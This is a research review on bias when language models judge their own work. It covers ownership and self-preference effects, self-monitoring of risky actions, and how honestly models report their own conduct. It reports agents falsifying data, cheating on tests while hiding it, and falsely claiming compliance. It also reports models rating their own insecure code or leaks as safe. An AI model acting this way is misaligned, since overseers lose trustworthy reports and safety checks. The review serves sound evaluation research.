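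But the models had few opportunities to undersell good work. The agents they built from scratch scored an average of 11 out of 100 on the hidden tests, and 20 of the 50 scored zero. Although 11 of these projects finished with at least 90 on the visible test cases, most had obvious shortcomings, so admitting partial failure was nearly always safe. The button experiments without control had the same weakness. A model that ended every report with "partly finished" would almost never have been wrong in this audit. A fairer test of whether models overrate or underrate their work would use tasks in which agents finish about half of the work, and would check every claim and admission in the same way.

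## Testing whether a model favours work because it is its own

GPT-5.2-Codex was far too confident in its finished patches, but this doesn't show that it favours its own work, because it might have rated anyone's patches just as highly. Michael and colleagues' test with ready-made answers leaves the same question open, because they presented every answer as the model's own.

A model that compares several answers and picks its own may also have a good reason, since its answer may be the best one.

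Researchers get around these problems in two ways. One is to keep the work fixed and change only its apparent author. A model shows an ownership effect if it rates the same work more favourably when the work appears to be its own. The other is to compare a model's ratings of its own work with its ratings of other models' work of equal quality. A model shows self-preference if it rates its own work higher. A model could have either tendency without the other. It might favour its own style without recognising the work as its own, or rate an answer more favourably when it is labelled "your answer", whoever wrote it.

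### The same answer in two turns

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested for an ownership effect in two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For each question, they presented each of the four options as the answer, once in the model's turn and once in the user's, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. The table shows how much higher the ratings and the calibration error were when the answer was in the model's turn rather than the user's, averaged over the six models.

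| Form of rating | Increase in average confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 points | 0.10 |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Words | 27 points | 0.26 |

The effect varied widely between models. When the models gave their ratings in words, Qwen3 30B was 46 points more confident in answers placed in its own turn, while Llama 3.1 70B was only 3 points more confident. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed gaps of 8 to 22 points. The six open models also gave higher average ratings to answers in their own turn on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options. None of these tests covered ratings of risk.

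The models rated answers lower in the user's turn than in the assistant's turn. Models often agree with users too readily, which should raise ratings of answers in the user's turn, so the ownership effect outweighed any such tendency.

However, the experiment changed the wording of the prompt as well as the position of the answer. The wording was "your answer" when the answer was in the model's turn and "the answer" otherwise. Either change, or both, could have caused the gap.

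Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models favour an answer in their own turn because they treat it as one they had grounds for giving. This is sensible in normal use, because the six models chose the right option for 58% to 83% of the questions, so an answer they had really given would usually be correct. In the experiment, however, the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, and three of them were wrong. Part of the ownership effect may therefore be a reasonable inference from misleading evidence.

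Moving an answer to the user's turn can also serve as a correction that needs no training or known outcomes. But it leaves much of the overconfidence in place, most of which comes from post-training rather than the chat format. Only one of the four options can be right, so their ratings should add up to 100%. Depending on the form of rating, they totalled 198% to 315% in the model's turn and still totalled 135% to 243% in the user's.

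It is also unclear whether the ratings became more informative or only lower. For percentages and words, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as average confidence, as it would if someone subtracted a constant from ratings that were too high. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUROC. One sign of a real improvement is that models rated some wrong answers as high as 60% when the answers appeared in the model's own turn, but close to zero when they appeared in the user's turn.

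### Changing only the position or only the label

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) took a wrong claim from an agent's own reasoning and put the identical text into a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. Because all the claims were wrong, the result doesn't show whether models would also object more often to accurate claims that appear outside their own reasoning.

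Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, isolated the effect of labelling work as the judge's own or another model's. To prevent writing style from revealing the author, they had ten models choose the 20 most useful elements for one story from a ready-made list of 200, each a single sentence. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each judge saw selections labelled as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false.

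The average rating was 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, while the true source made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own. Compared with unlabelled selections, six judges rated "their own" work higher and "another" model's work lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings of "their own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings of the other model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the other model's more. A gap between the two labels can therefore arise even when a model doesn't overrate its own work.

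The effect was smaller and less uniform when Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, rated on a 10-point scale. The "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points and the novelty rating by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12. Neither task has a correct rating, so the experiments show that labels change judgements but can't show which label makes them more accurate.

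The anonymous labels matter because a real model's reputation can also affect the scores when the model is named. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, used the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. As Chae and colleagues point out, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, so Claude appeared to favour itself and Gemini appeared to be biased against itself.

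### Preferring an answer because it is better

Most studies of self-preference hide the author and test whether a model still chooses its own work. In Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), an influential early study, models judged summaries of news articles. The models could recognise their own summaries to some extent and tended to prefer them. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' self-preference rose in proportion. The researchers took this as initial evidence that recognition causes self-preference.

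A news article has no single correct summary, however, so a model's preference for its own may be deserved. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead used tasks with checkable answers: MMLU, the mathematics problems of MATH500 and a set of programming exercises. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without seeing which model had written each answer. To separate deserved from undeserved preference, the researchers looked at the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right.

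When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 72B was right in 97% of the cases in which it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU.

These figures are compatible because the model was seldom the one that was wrong. Suppose a model is right on 96 of 100 such questions and always picks its own answer. Then 96% of its choices are correct, but it chooses wrongly on all four questions it got wrong. Judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before choosing, and less often still when they were models trained to reason at length.

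Even a figure of 86% doesn't prove that authorship matters. A model that has solved a problem incorrectly may judge its wrong solution to be correct, and would then choose it no matter who had written it. Or it may be unable to tell which answer is right and choose more or less at random.

### Questions the judge got wrong

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and measured the probability that it would vote for its own wrong answer over a correct one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the probability again:

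excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

Both votes are against the same correct answer, and the question is equally hard for the judge each time. If the judge votes for wrong answers only because it can't tell which answer is right, the excess should be about zero. The table shows the results for five of the 11 judges.

| Judge | MATH500, vote for own wrong answer | MATH500, excess | MMLU, vote for own wrong answer | MMLU, excess |
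|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48% | −2 points | 54% | +3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54% | +20 points | 62% | +19 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | −5 points | 36% | 0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | −4 points | 65% | +23 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43% | +1 point | 43% | +1 point |

Averaged over all 11 judges, the comparison removed 99% of the apparent self-preference on MATH500. The average vote for a judge's own wrong answer was 39%, and the average excess was 2 percentage points. Negative excesses offset positive ones in that average, and the two largest Qwen models kept significant excesses of 12 and 20 points. Those two results come from only 24 and 20 questions, because strong models make few mistakes on this set.

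On MMLU, the average vote was 49% and the average excess was 7 points. Seven of the 11 judges kept a significant excess, from 3 to 23 points. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that post-training may give models a persuasive style that they find convincing in their own answers, but they did not test this.

A judge might also prefer its own wrong answer because it still rates that answer as correct but easily identifies another model's different mistake. To check this, the researchers kept only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer. The results were consistent with the main results but less precise.

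The comparison also changes the result for the news summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues reran that experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both models voted for their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' weaker summaries. This result depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were weaker.

Even strict criteria don't remove self-preference altogether. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade each piece of work against a list of yes-or-no criteria. A program could check each criterion, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether code passed a particular test. For each judge, the researchers calculated

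ratio = share of its own failures that it passed ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passed

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instructions for writing, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two significantly so. On code, eight had ratios significantly above 1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.8 and GPT-5 at 20. GPT-5 can't have passed more than 100% of its own failures, so a ratio of 20 means it passed at most 5% of the other models' failures. Its ratio is very high partly because it was so good at catching failures in their code.

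GPT-5 also writes better code than most of the other models, so its remaining mistakes may be harder for any judge to notice. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the work by how accurately all 12 judges had graded it. GPT-5's ratio was lower within these groups, but still between 7 and 15 in three of the four. The group that was easiest to grade showed no self-preference.

This control is weaker than the one Roytburg and colleagues used, because it measures what is hard for judges in general. If GPT-5 misreads a problem that other models understand, it may write faulty code and later pass that code because of the same misreading. It might be just as likely to pass another model's code with the same fault.

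### Familiar text and recognition

Another possible cause is that a model prefers the kind of writing its training makes it most likely to produce. It would then rank its own answers highly even if it didn't know it had written them.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured the resulting disagreement between judges. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

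rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

If the other models place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is 2. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did. The table compares this measure with two alternatives for four of the models.

| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Rank bias | Own score minus others' score (0–5 scale) | Share of rival answers ranked below its own |
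|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 90% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 19% |

Claude almost always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges usually ranked Claude's answer first too. Qwen rarely ranked its own answers near the top, but still ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, yet ranked them more than two places higher than they did. This can happen when a strict judge gives every answer a low score but scores its own higher than the rest. A model can therefore have self-preference without positive bias, or the reverse.

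Ansari and colleagues then gave the judges the name of the model that had written each answer. On the same 200 questions, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. If self-preference depended mainly on judges recognising their own answers, the names should have increased it. The result fits better with a preference for familiar style or content, although a model may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Terra" with itself. That might also explain why the names did not have the effect that "your own selection" had in Chae and colleagues' experiment.

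Without completed rankings by doctors, the medical rankings don't show which judges were right. If a model ranked its own answer higher than the other seven models did, it may have overrated the answer or judged it more accurately.

Chae and colleagues found no preference among models for their own work when they removed writing style. Before adding any labels, they had their ten judges rate all 300 selections of story elements blind. Seven judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections among the best. After excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores, and adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, they found an average preference of 0.003 points.

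A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by guessing. On this task, therefore, a model's familiarity with its own choices was not enough to make it favour them. Familiarity may still matter for prose, where a model's habits appear in every sentence.

Models may also favour their own work because they recognise it. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference correlated more strongly with a judge's ability to identify its own output and with the length of that output than with how predictable the text was to the judge. But these correlations can't show that recognition causes the preference, since a distinctive style could make text both easier for the model that wrote it to recognise and more appealing to that model.

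### Steering a judge away from its own work

If self-preference had a separate representation inside a model, researchers might be able to remove it without damaging the model's other judgements. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. A majority vote of three other models decided which summary was better.

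In one method, Barzdukas and colleagues record the model's internal activity during unbiased and biased choices, then subtract the biased average from the unbiased one. The difference is a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to the model's activity while it judges. A second method finds a similar vector by repeated adjustment. They tried each method both with and without showing the model who wrote the work it was judging.

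Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the choices in which Llama had wrongly preferred its own summary, but they also reversed between 47% and 93% of the choices in which it had rightly preferred its own. They worked largely by making the model less likely to choose its own summaries, whether or not they were better. Further training on examples was more selective, reversing 49% of the wrong choices and 11% of the right ones.

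### Agents that rate each other's patches

Agents might still overrate their finished work because of self-preference, rating a patch higher when it resembles what they would write. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having two of their models judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. The table shows the average estimated chance that a patch was correct.

| Judge | GPT-5.2-Codex's patches | Gemini 3 Pro's patches |
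|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. GPT had solved 35% of the full set of 100 tasks and Gemini 22%, so a real difference in quality could explain much of why GPT seems to favour itself and Gemini its rival.

The four figures also give a rough estimate of self-preference. The judges gave their own patches 73% on average and each other's 71%. Each judge and each set of patches counts once in each average, so differences in leniency and quality cancel out, leaving 2 percentage points in favour of their own work. With only 25 tasks, the true figure could be much larger or negative.

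The overconfidence was much larger than that. The two models overrated their own patches by about 45 points and each other's by about 43, measured against the success rates on the full 100 tasks.

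## Self-ratings of safety

Developers also ask agents to rate whether an action is safe, and sometimes use the rating to decide whether to allow the action. An agent may check its own code for security flaws before the code is added to a project, or rate the risk of an email before sending it. If it rates the risk too low, the action may cause harm before anyone else reviews it.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether such ratings depend on where the action appears in the conversation. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated the correctness or risk of actions, usually from 0 to 10. The models rated actions in a new conversation where the user's message contained the action, in the same reply that produced it, or in their next turn, after the user had asked for a rating.

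The models were more lenient when the action appeared in their own turn. In one test, insecure code was five times as likely to be approved in self-review as in a new conversation. In an office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large differences in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

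The effect was strongest for work the model itself had just produced. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had placed ready-made answers in the model's turn. When Khullar and colleagues did the same with other models' work, the change of turn often made no difference to ratings of code. If the prompts in the new conversation had simply invited stricter ratings, the gap should have been just as large for other models' code. The exception was a set of 200 ready-made computer-use scenarios, half of them scam emails, for which the ratings shifted even though the models had not taken the actions.

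Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code changed its average ratings little, typically by no more than 0.5 points. The labels in Chae and colleagues' experiment also had a small effect, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason about insecure code and found no consistent trend in its leniency.

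### Bad work gained the most

The researchers had outcomes for only one kind of rating, the correctness of code. They ran the official tests on patches for SWE-bench coding tasks that a weaker model had failed. Ratings of patches that passed were similar in all formats, but ratings of patches that failed rose when the model rated them as its own. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented them as Claude's own. A developer who tests a self-monitoring agent only on ready-made examples could therefore overestimate its reliability.

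The remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes more compute, because the model has to process the material again. But it lowers ratings mainly on failures and raises AUROC, so the model becomes better at distinguishing failures from successes, not just stricter.

Other work may not show a gain of this size. An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for judging patches, and the agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied did little better than guessing when they reviewed finished patches on a harder benchmark. The failures in this sample may have been unusually easy to spot.

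### Which of two risk ratings is right

The study has no outcomes for safety comparable to the test results for correctness. It mostly compares a model's rating in one format with its rating in another. If the same action gets a risk rating of 9 in a new conversation and 2 in the model's own turn, at least one rating is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Khullar and colleagues suspect that self-monitoring loses accuracy for safety too, because a model's ratings of its own actions differ more from its neutral ratings. Their reasoning depends on treating the neutral ratings as the standard for accuracy.

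The researchers kept only code that contained a security flaw, so a lower risk rating was almost certainly less accurate. But without safe code for comparison, the test can't show whether a new conversation helps a model recognise dangerous code or only makes it more suspicious. The 200 computer-use scenarios included harmless notifications, and the researchers had estimated the risk of each scenario. However, the reported results measure how much ratings shifted between formats, not how far they were from those estimates.

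The effect is also not universal. Khullar and colleagues had models rate the harmfulness of ready-made essays, and report that ratings shifted in the model's own favour more often than against it. But on average, only three of the ten models were more lenient towards essays presented as their own, by at most 0.74 points. The other seven were harsher, Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points, and the mean across all ten was about half a point harsher. Many small favourable shifts and a few large unfavourable ones could produce both results, but these averages are not evidence that models are generally lenient towards ready-made work presented as their own.

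### Judging misconduct afterwards

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models tasks with a performance target that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. Some agents falsified data to reach the target. Four of the models then judged the records of all the runs, including their own, on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 or more meant intentional misconduct. The prompt described the work only as that of "an AI agent", so leniency towards their own runs would be self-preference rather than a response to a label.

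The table compares each judge with the median of the other three, first on its own runs and then on those of other models.

| Judge | Own runs it called misconduct | Own runs the other judges called misconduct | Difference on own runs | Difference on other models' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 points | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.8% | 21.2% | −2.5 points | +4.0 points |
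| Grok 4.20 | 59.0% | 62.8% | −3.8 points | +3.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 43.8% | −5.0 points | −1.5 points |

GPT-5.5 and Grok were stricter than the other judges towards other models but more lenient towards themselves, with self-preferences of 6.5 and 7.4 points respectively. Gemini was somewhat lenient towards every model. Claude's own runs contained no misconduct for it to excuse. The differences are small, since each model had about 80 runs and 5 points is therefore four runs. The self-ratings are also compared only with the opinions of other models, which could share the same blind spots.

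The 11 models that had committed misconduct identified between 61% (gpt-oss-20b) and 96% (Qwen3.6 Max) of the runs in which they had done so. This doesn't prove that they recognised it at the time. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives more direct evidence, from coding tasks in which a test contradicted the instructions. In 454 of 467 episodes of cheating, the agent had acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning. In 159 of the 467 (34%), the agent knew about the conflict and did not tell the user. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never cheated in 240 episodes and reported the faulty test in 238.

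Models' reports after a violation differ just as widely in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026). Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had kept to the rules in 12 of 20 cases, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. These figures cover only runs in which the agent had broken a rule or cheated, so, like most counts of false completion claims, they can show only errors in the model's favor.

### Descriptions of their own conduct in general

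Developers can't test a model in every situation, so they may ask it how it would behave. The first studies of models' self-descriptions used personality questionnaires written for people. According to *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models shifted their answers towards traits that people approve of. Several could recognise a personality test from as few as five questions, and telling them it was one also shifted their answers. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that self-reported traits did not reliably predict behaviour. Giving a model a persona changed how it described itself but had little or no consistent effect on what it did.

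Questionnaires designed for humans may ask about the wrong things, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. He compared the models' answers with how 151 people rated the models' responses to ordinary requests. Across the 25 models, self-descriptions and human ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09. For caution the correlation was −0.14, even though people rated caution more consistently than any other trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less cautious than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more cautious than average.

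On how well models adapt to and engage with a request, their self-descriptions correlated much more strongly with the ratings of other language models (0.53) than with those of people (0.18). This is a reason to be wary of using models as the standard. The correlations compare how the models rank, so they don't show whether models overrate themselves.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, also measured the direction of the error. They tested nine models on nine sets of tasks, running three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. For each kind of situation, they compared how often a model did something, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objected, with the model's own prediction of that rate. Models underestimated their harmful behaviour by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 42 points on PropensityBench, a benchmark for safety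 risks in agents.

Blandfort and Pawar also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". Where a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for these agents. Where a high rate was a sign of ability, they predicted higher rates for themselves. The models therefore favoured themselves rather than just giving low numbers. However, the researchers added this comparison after seeing the main results.

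The models rated themselves favourably while knowing almost nothing about their own habits. When they predicted their behaviour from a general description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but predictions about AI agents in general did just as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.35. So a model that writes "I would not do that" is mostly describing how AI assistants are supposed to behave.

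Models also overstate how strictly they refuse harmful requests. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models for their rules on 45 kinds of request and then tested whether they followed them. Behaviour matched the stated rules in 80% of tests for o4-mini and 25% for Llama 3.3 70B. But o4-mini's rules for 13 of the 45 kinds were too vague to test, often because it declined to describe them. In most mismatches, a model had claimed that it always refused a kind of request and then complied with one. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, claimed that it always refused requests for religious proselytising, but wrote a post promoting Hinduism when asked.

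That example also shows that breaking a stated rule isn't necessarily dangerous. All 14,072 mismatches came from requests for which the scoring expected a refusal whichever type of rule the model had given, so on these requests the test could detect models that were laxer than their rules, but not stricter.

### Accurate admissions and false ones

Some models' self-descriptions match their behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code or take large risks, and the models could later describe these habits even though the training data never stated them (summarised in Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*).

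Models taught wrong trivia answers or insecure code often become harmful on unrelated subjects too. Vaugrante and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 in this way and then retrained them on correct material. Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

After retraining, the models' self-ratings were further from their measured harmfulness. On scales from 0 to 1, the trivia models had an average harmfulness of 0.71 and rated themselves at 0.62. Retraining reduced their harmfulness to 0.43 and their self-rating to 0.14. The two scales aren't equivalent, partly because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten replies to each question. Even so, the self-ratings improved much more than the behaviour did, so a developer who relied on them would overestimate how well the retraining had worked.

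The form of the question also affects self-ratings. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material and asked each version whether it was more like a well-behaved or a badly behaved AI system. Versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the badly behaved one at least 96% of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the well-behaved one, although they also gave many harmful answers. On a graded measure, however, the self-ratings of these three versions rose from 0.04 before training to between 0.28 and 0.41, partly reflecting a change that the forced choice had hidden.

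When these models rated answers one at a time, they overrated the harm of harmless answers and underrated the harm of harmful ones, whether the answers were their own or another model's. They seem to rate too close to the middle of the scale rather than favour their own work.

Models can also accuse themselves falsely. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was asked 40 questions about each of four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, and it admitted to each trait in 7 or 8 of its answers. Two Qwen models did so at most once in 40. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since a model can invent citations without special training. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which a model that had learned from a harmless one confessed in detail to having bad goals. The confession matched no goal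 that the researchers had implanted, and its details largely followed the wording of the question.

Training can make admissions more reliable. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer and rewarded its honesty regardless of how well the model had done the task. This reduces the incentive to hide a fault that earned a good score. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the rate of missed misbehaviour as low. The training still has to overcome leniency, because the confession follows the answer in the same conversation, and Khullar and colleagues found models lenient in that arrangement.

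In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes and found that this also led it to admit secret goals they had assigned it. They checked for both missed and false admissions, and found false ones in at most 1% of cases. Asking the model whether it had done harm worked least well, partly because some of the secret goals were not clearly harmful. The researchers also suspect that post-training makes models especially reluctant to call themselves "harmful" or "unsafe".

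## Estimating optimism when outcomes are unknown

Khullar and colleagues had no outcomes to check, so they couldn't show which of two conflicting safety ratings was right. Many other self-ratings have the same problem. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2028. Research proposals and stories have no answer key. If one action in ten thousand causes serious harm, a test of a few hundred actions will probably include none that do.

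When outcomes are unknown, researchers have tried to detect optimism from a model's ratings of its own work alone, or by comparing them with ratings from other models. Human studies give reason to be cautious about these methods, because depressed people's apparent advantage in judging themselves accurately was larger where there was no objective standard.

### Asking about success and failure separately

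Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work, business, public policy and health. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but finds some topics less familiar than others. The model estimates the chance that the student passes and, in a separate request, the chance that the student doesn't. Both answers are whole numbers from 0 to 100. The score is

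Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the failure estimate. If the model gives a higher chance of success when asked directly, Skew is positive and Cho and Koshiyama call the model optimistic. Of the 16 models they tested, 14 had a positive Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had a negative Skew.

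Removing the brackets gives

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The formula is symmetric in the two estimates, so swapping them doesn't change the Skew. A model that gives an 80% chance of success and a 35% chance of failure has a Skew of +15, and so does a model with those estimates reversed. The rule classifies both as optimistic, even though the second rates failure as more likely than success.

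The paper's examples have this problem. Its abstract describes a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The Skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic, although the model's probability of success is almost five times its probability of failure. For the student's exam, GPT-5.4 put passing at 72% and failing at 20%. Cho and Koshiyama call this response pessimistic because the Skew is −8.

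Skew also misses optimism in a model whose estimates are consistent with each other. If the true chances are 40% for success and 60% for failure, a model that answers 70% and 30% has a Skew of zero, even though it overrates success by 30 points.

Let t be the true percentage chance of success, a the error in the success estimate and b the error in the failure estimate. The estimates are t + a and 100 − t + b, and Skew is a + b. An optimist overrates success and underrates failure, so a is positive, b is negative, and they offset each other in Skew. Measuring optimism requires a − b instead, which equals P(success) − P(failure) + 100 − 2t and can't be calculated without knowing t.

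Skew does measure how much a model overestimates the chance of whatever outcome the question names, good or bad. Exactly one of the two outcomes will happen, so the base rate across both questions is 50%, whatever the true chance of success. The average of the two estimates minus 50 is half the Skew, so a Skew of +10 means that the model's estimates are 5 points too high on average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a much larger excess of this kind when models rated four answers, only one of which could be right.

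This tendency seems to be a stable property of each model. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, Skew varied much more between models (a standard deviation of 7.2 points) than between languages within one model (1.5 points). Models contradict themselves only when they have to estimate the probability. When a scenario stated it, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated the figure and Skew was zero.

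The average estimates of six models, from a smaller pilot, show how little the labels have to do with hope or gloom:

| Model | Average chance of success | Average chance of failure | Skew | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | Optimistic |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | Optimistic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | Optimistic |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | Optimistic |
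| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | Optimistic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | Pessimistic |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rated failure as more likely than success. Haiku and Gemini Pro leaned further towards failure than Sonnet, the "pessimistic" model. Cho and Koshiyama noticed part of the problem and attributed GPT-5.4-mini's score to inflation of both estimates rather than to optimism, but they still labelled the model "optimistic".

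### Post-training, a warning and depressive realism

The same algebra changes how to interpret the paper's comparison of 11 base models with their post-trained versions, from which Cho and Koshiyama concluded that post-training sets the direction of the bias. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41. These shifts are changes in the total probability that the models gave to success and failure together, which should be 100%. Post-training brought the total closer to 100% in the smallest Llama, where it rose from about 66% to 107%, and in Qwen3 14B, where it fell from 116% to 100%. In Qwen3 4B, it moved the total away from 100%, to about 85%. Post-training therefore affects how models assign probabilities, and does so differently in the two families, but we can't tell from these figures whether it makes them more optimistic.

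In another test, Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overrate good outcomes and underrate bad ones, and told it to correct for this. The mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, and they say this removed about a third of the model's Skew of +10. The means don't support this claim. If the mean covers both questions, Skew is twice the mean minus 100, so it was −1 before the warning and −8 after it. If the mean covers only one question, it isn't enough to calculate Skew.

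Even with consistent numbers, the test could not show whether the warning worked. A model that followed it perfectly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure by the same amount, leaving Skew unchanged.

Cho and Koshiyama also remark that Sonnet's pessimism is not depressive realism, because its estimates of failure are nearly accurate while its estimates of success are too low. By "accurate" they mean close to 50%, but the scenarios are invented, and nobody knows how many of the students would pass or how many of the shops would make a profit. If 45% of the scenarios would end in success, Sonnet's average of 43.4% for success is almost right, and its 48.9% for failure is about 6 points too low. The two averages should add up to 100%, so they must be wrong by 7.7 points in total, but the data can't show how much of the error belongs to each or whether Sonnet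 is more realistic than the other models.

### Checking forecasts against each other

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies ten consistency checks to language models. The simplest is to ask about an event and its opposite. Another compares the model's answers to a question and to a paraphrase of it. A third tests whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both.

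Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by exploiting a contradiction. If a model gives an event the probability p and its opposite the probability q, the profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

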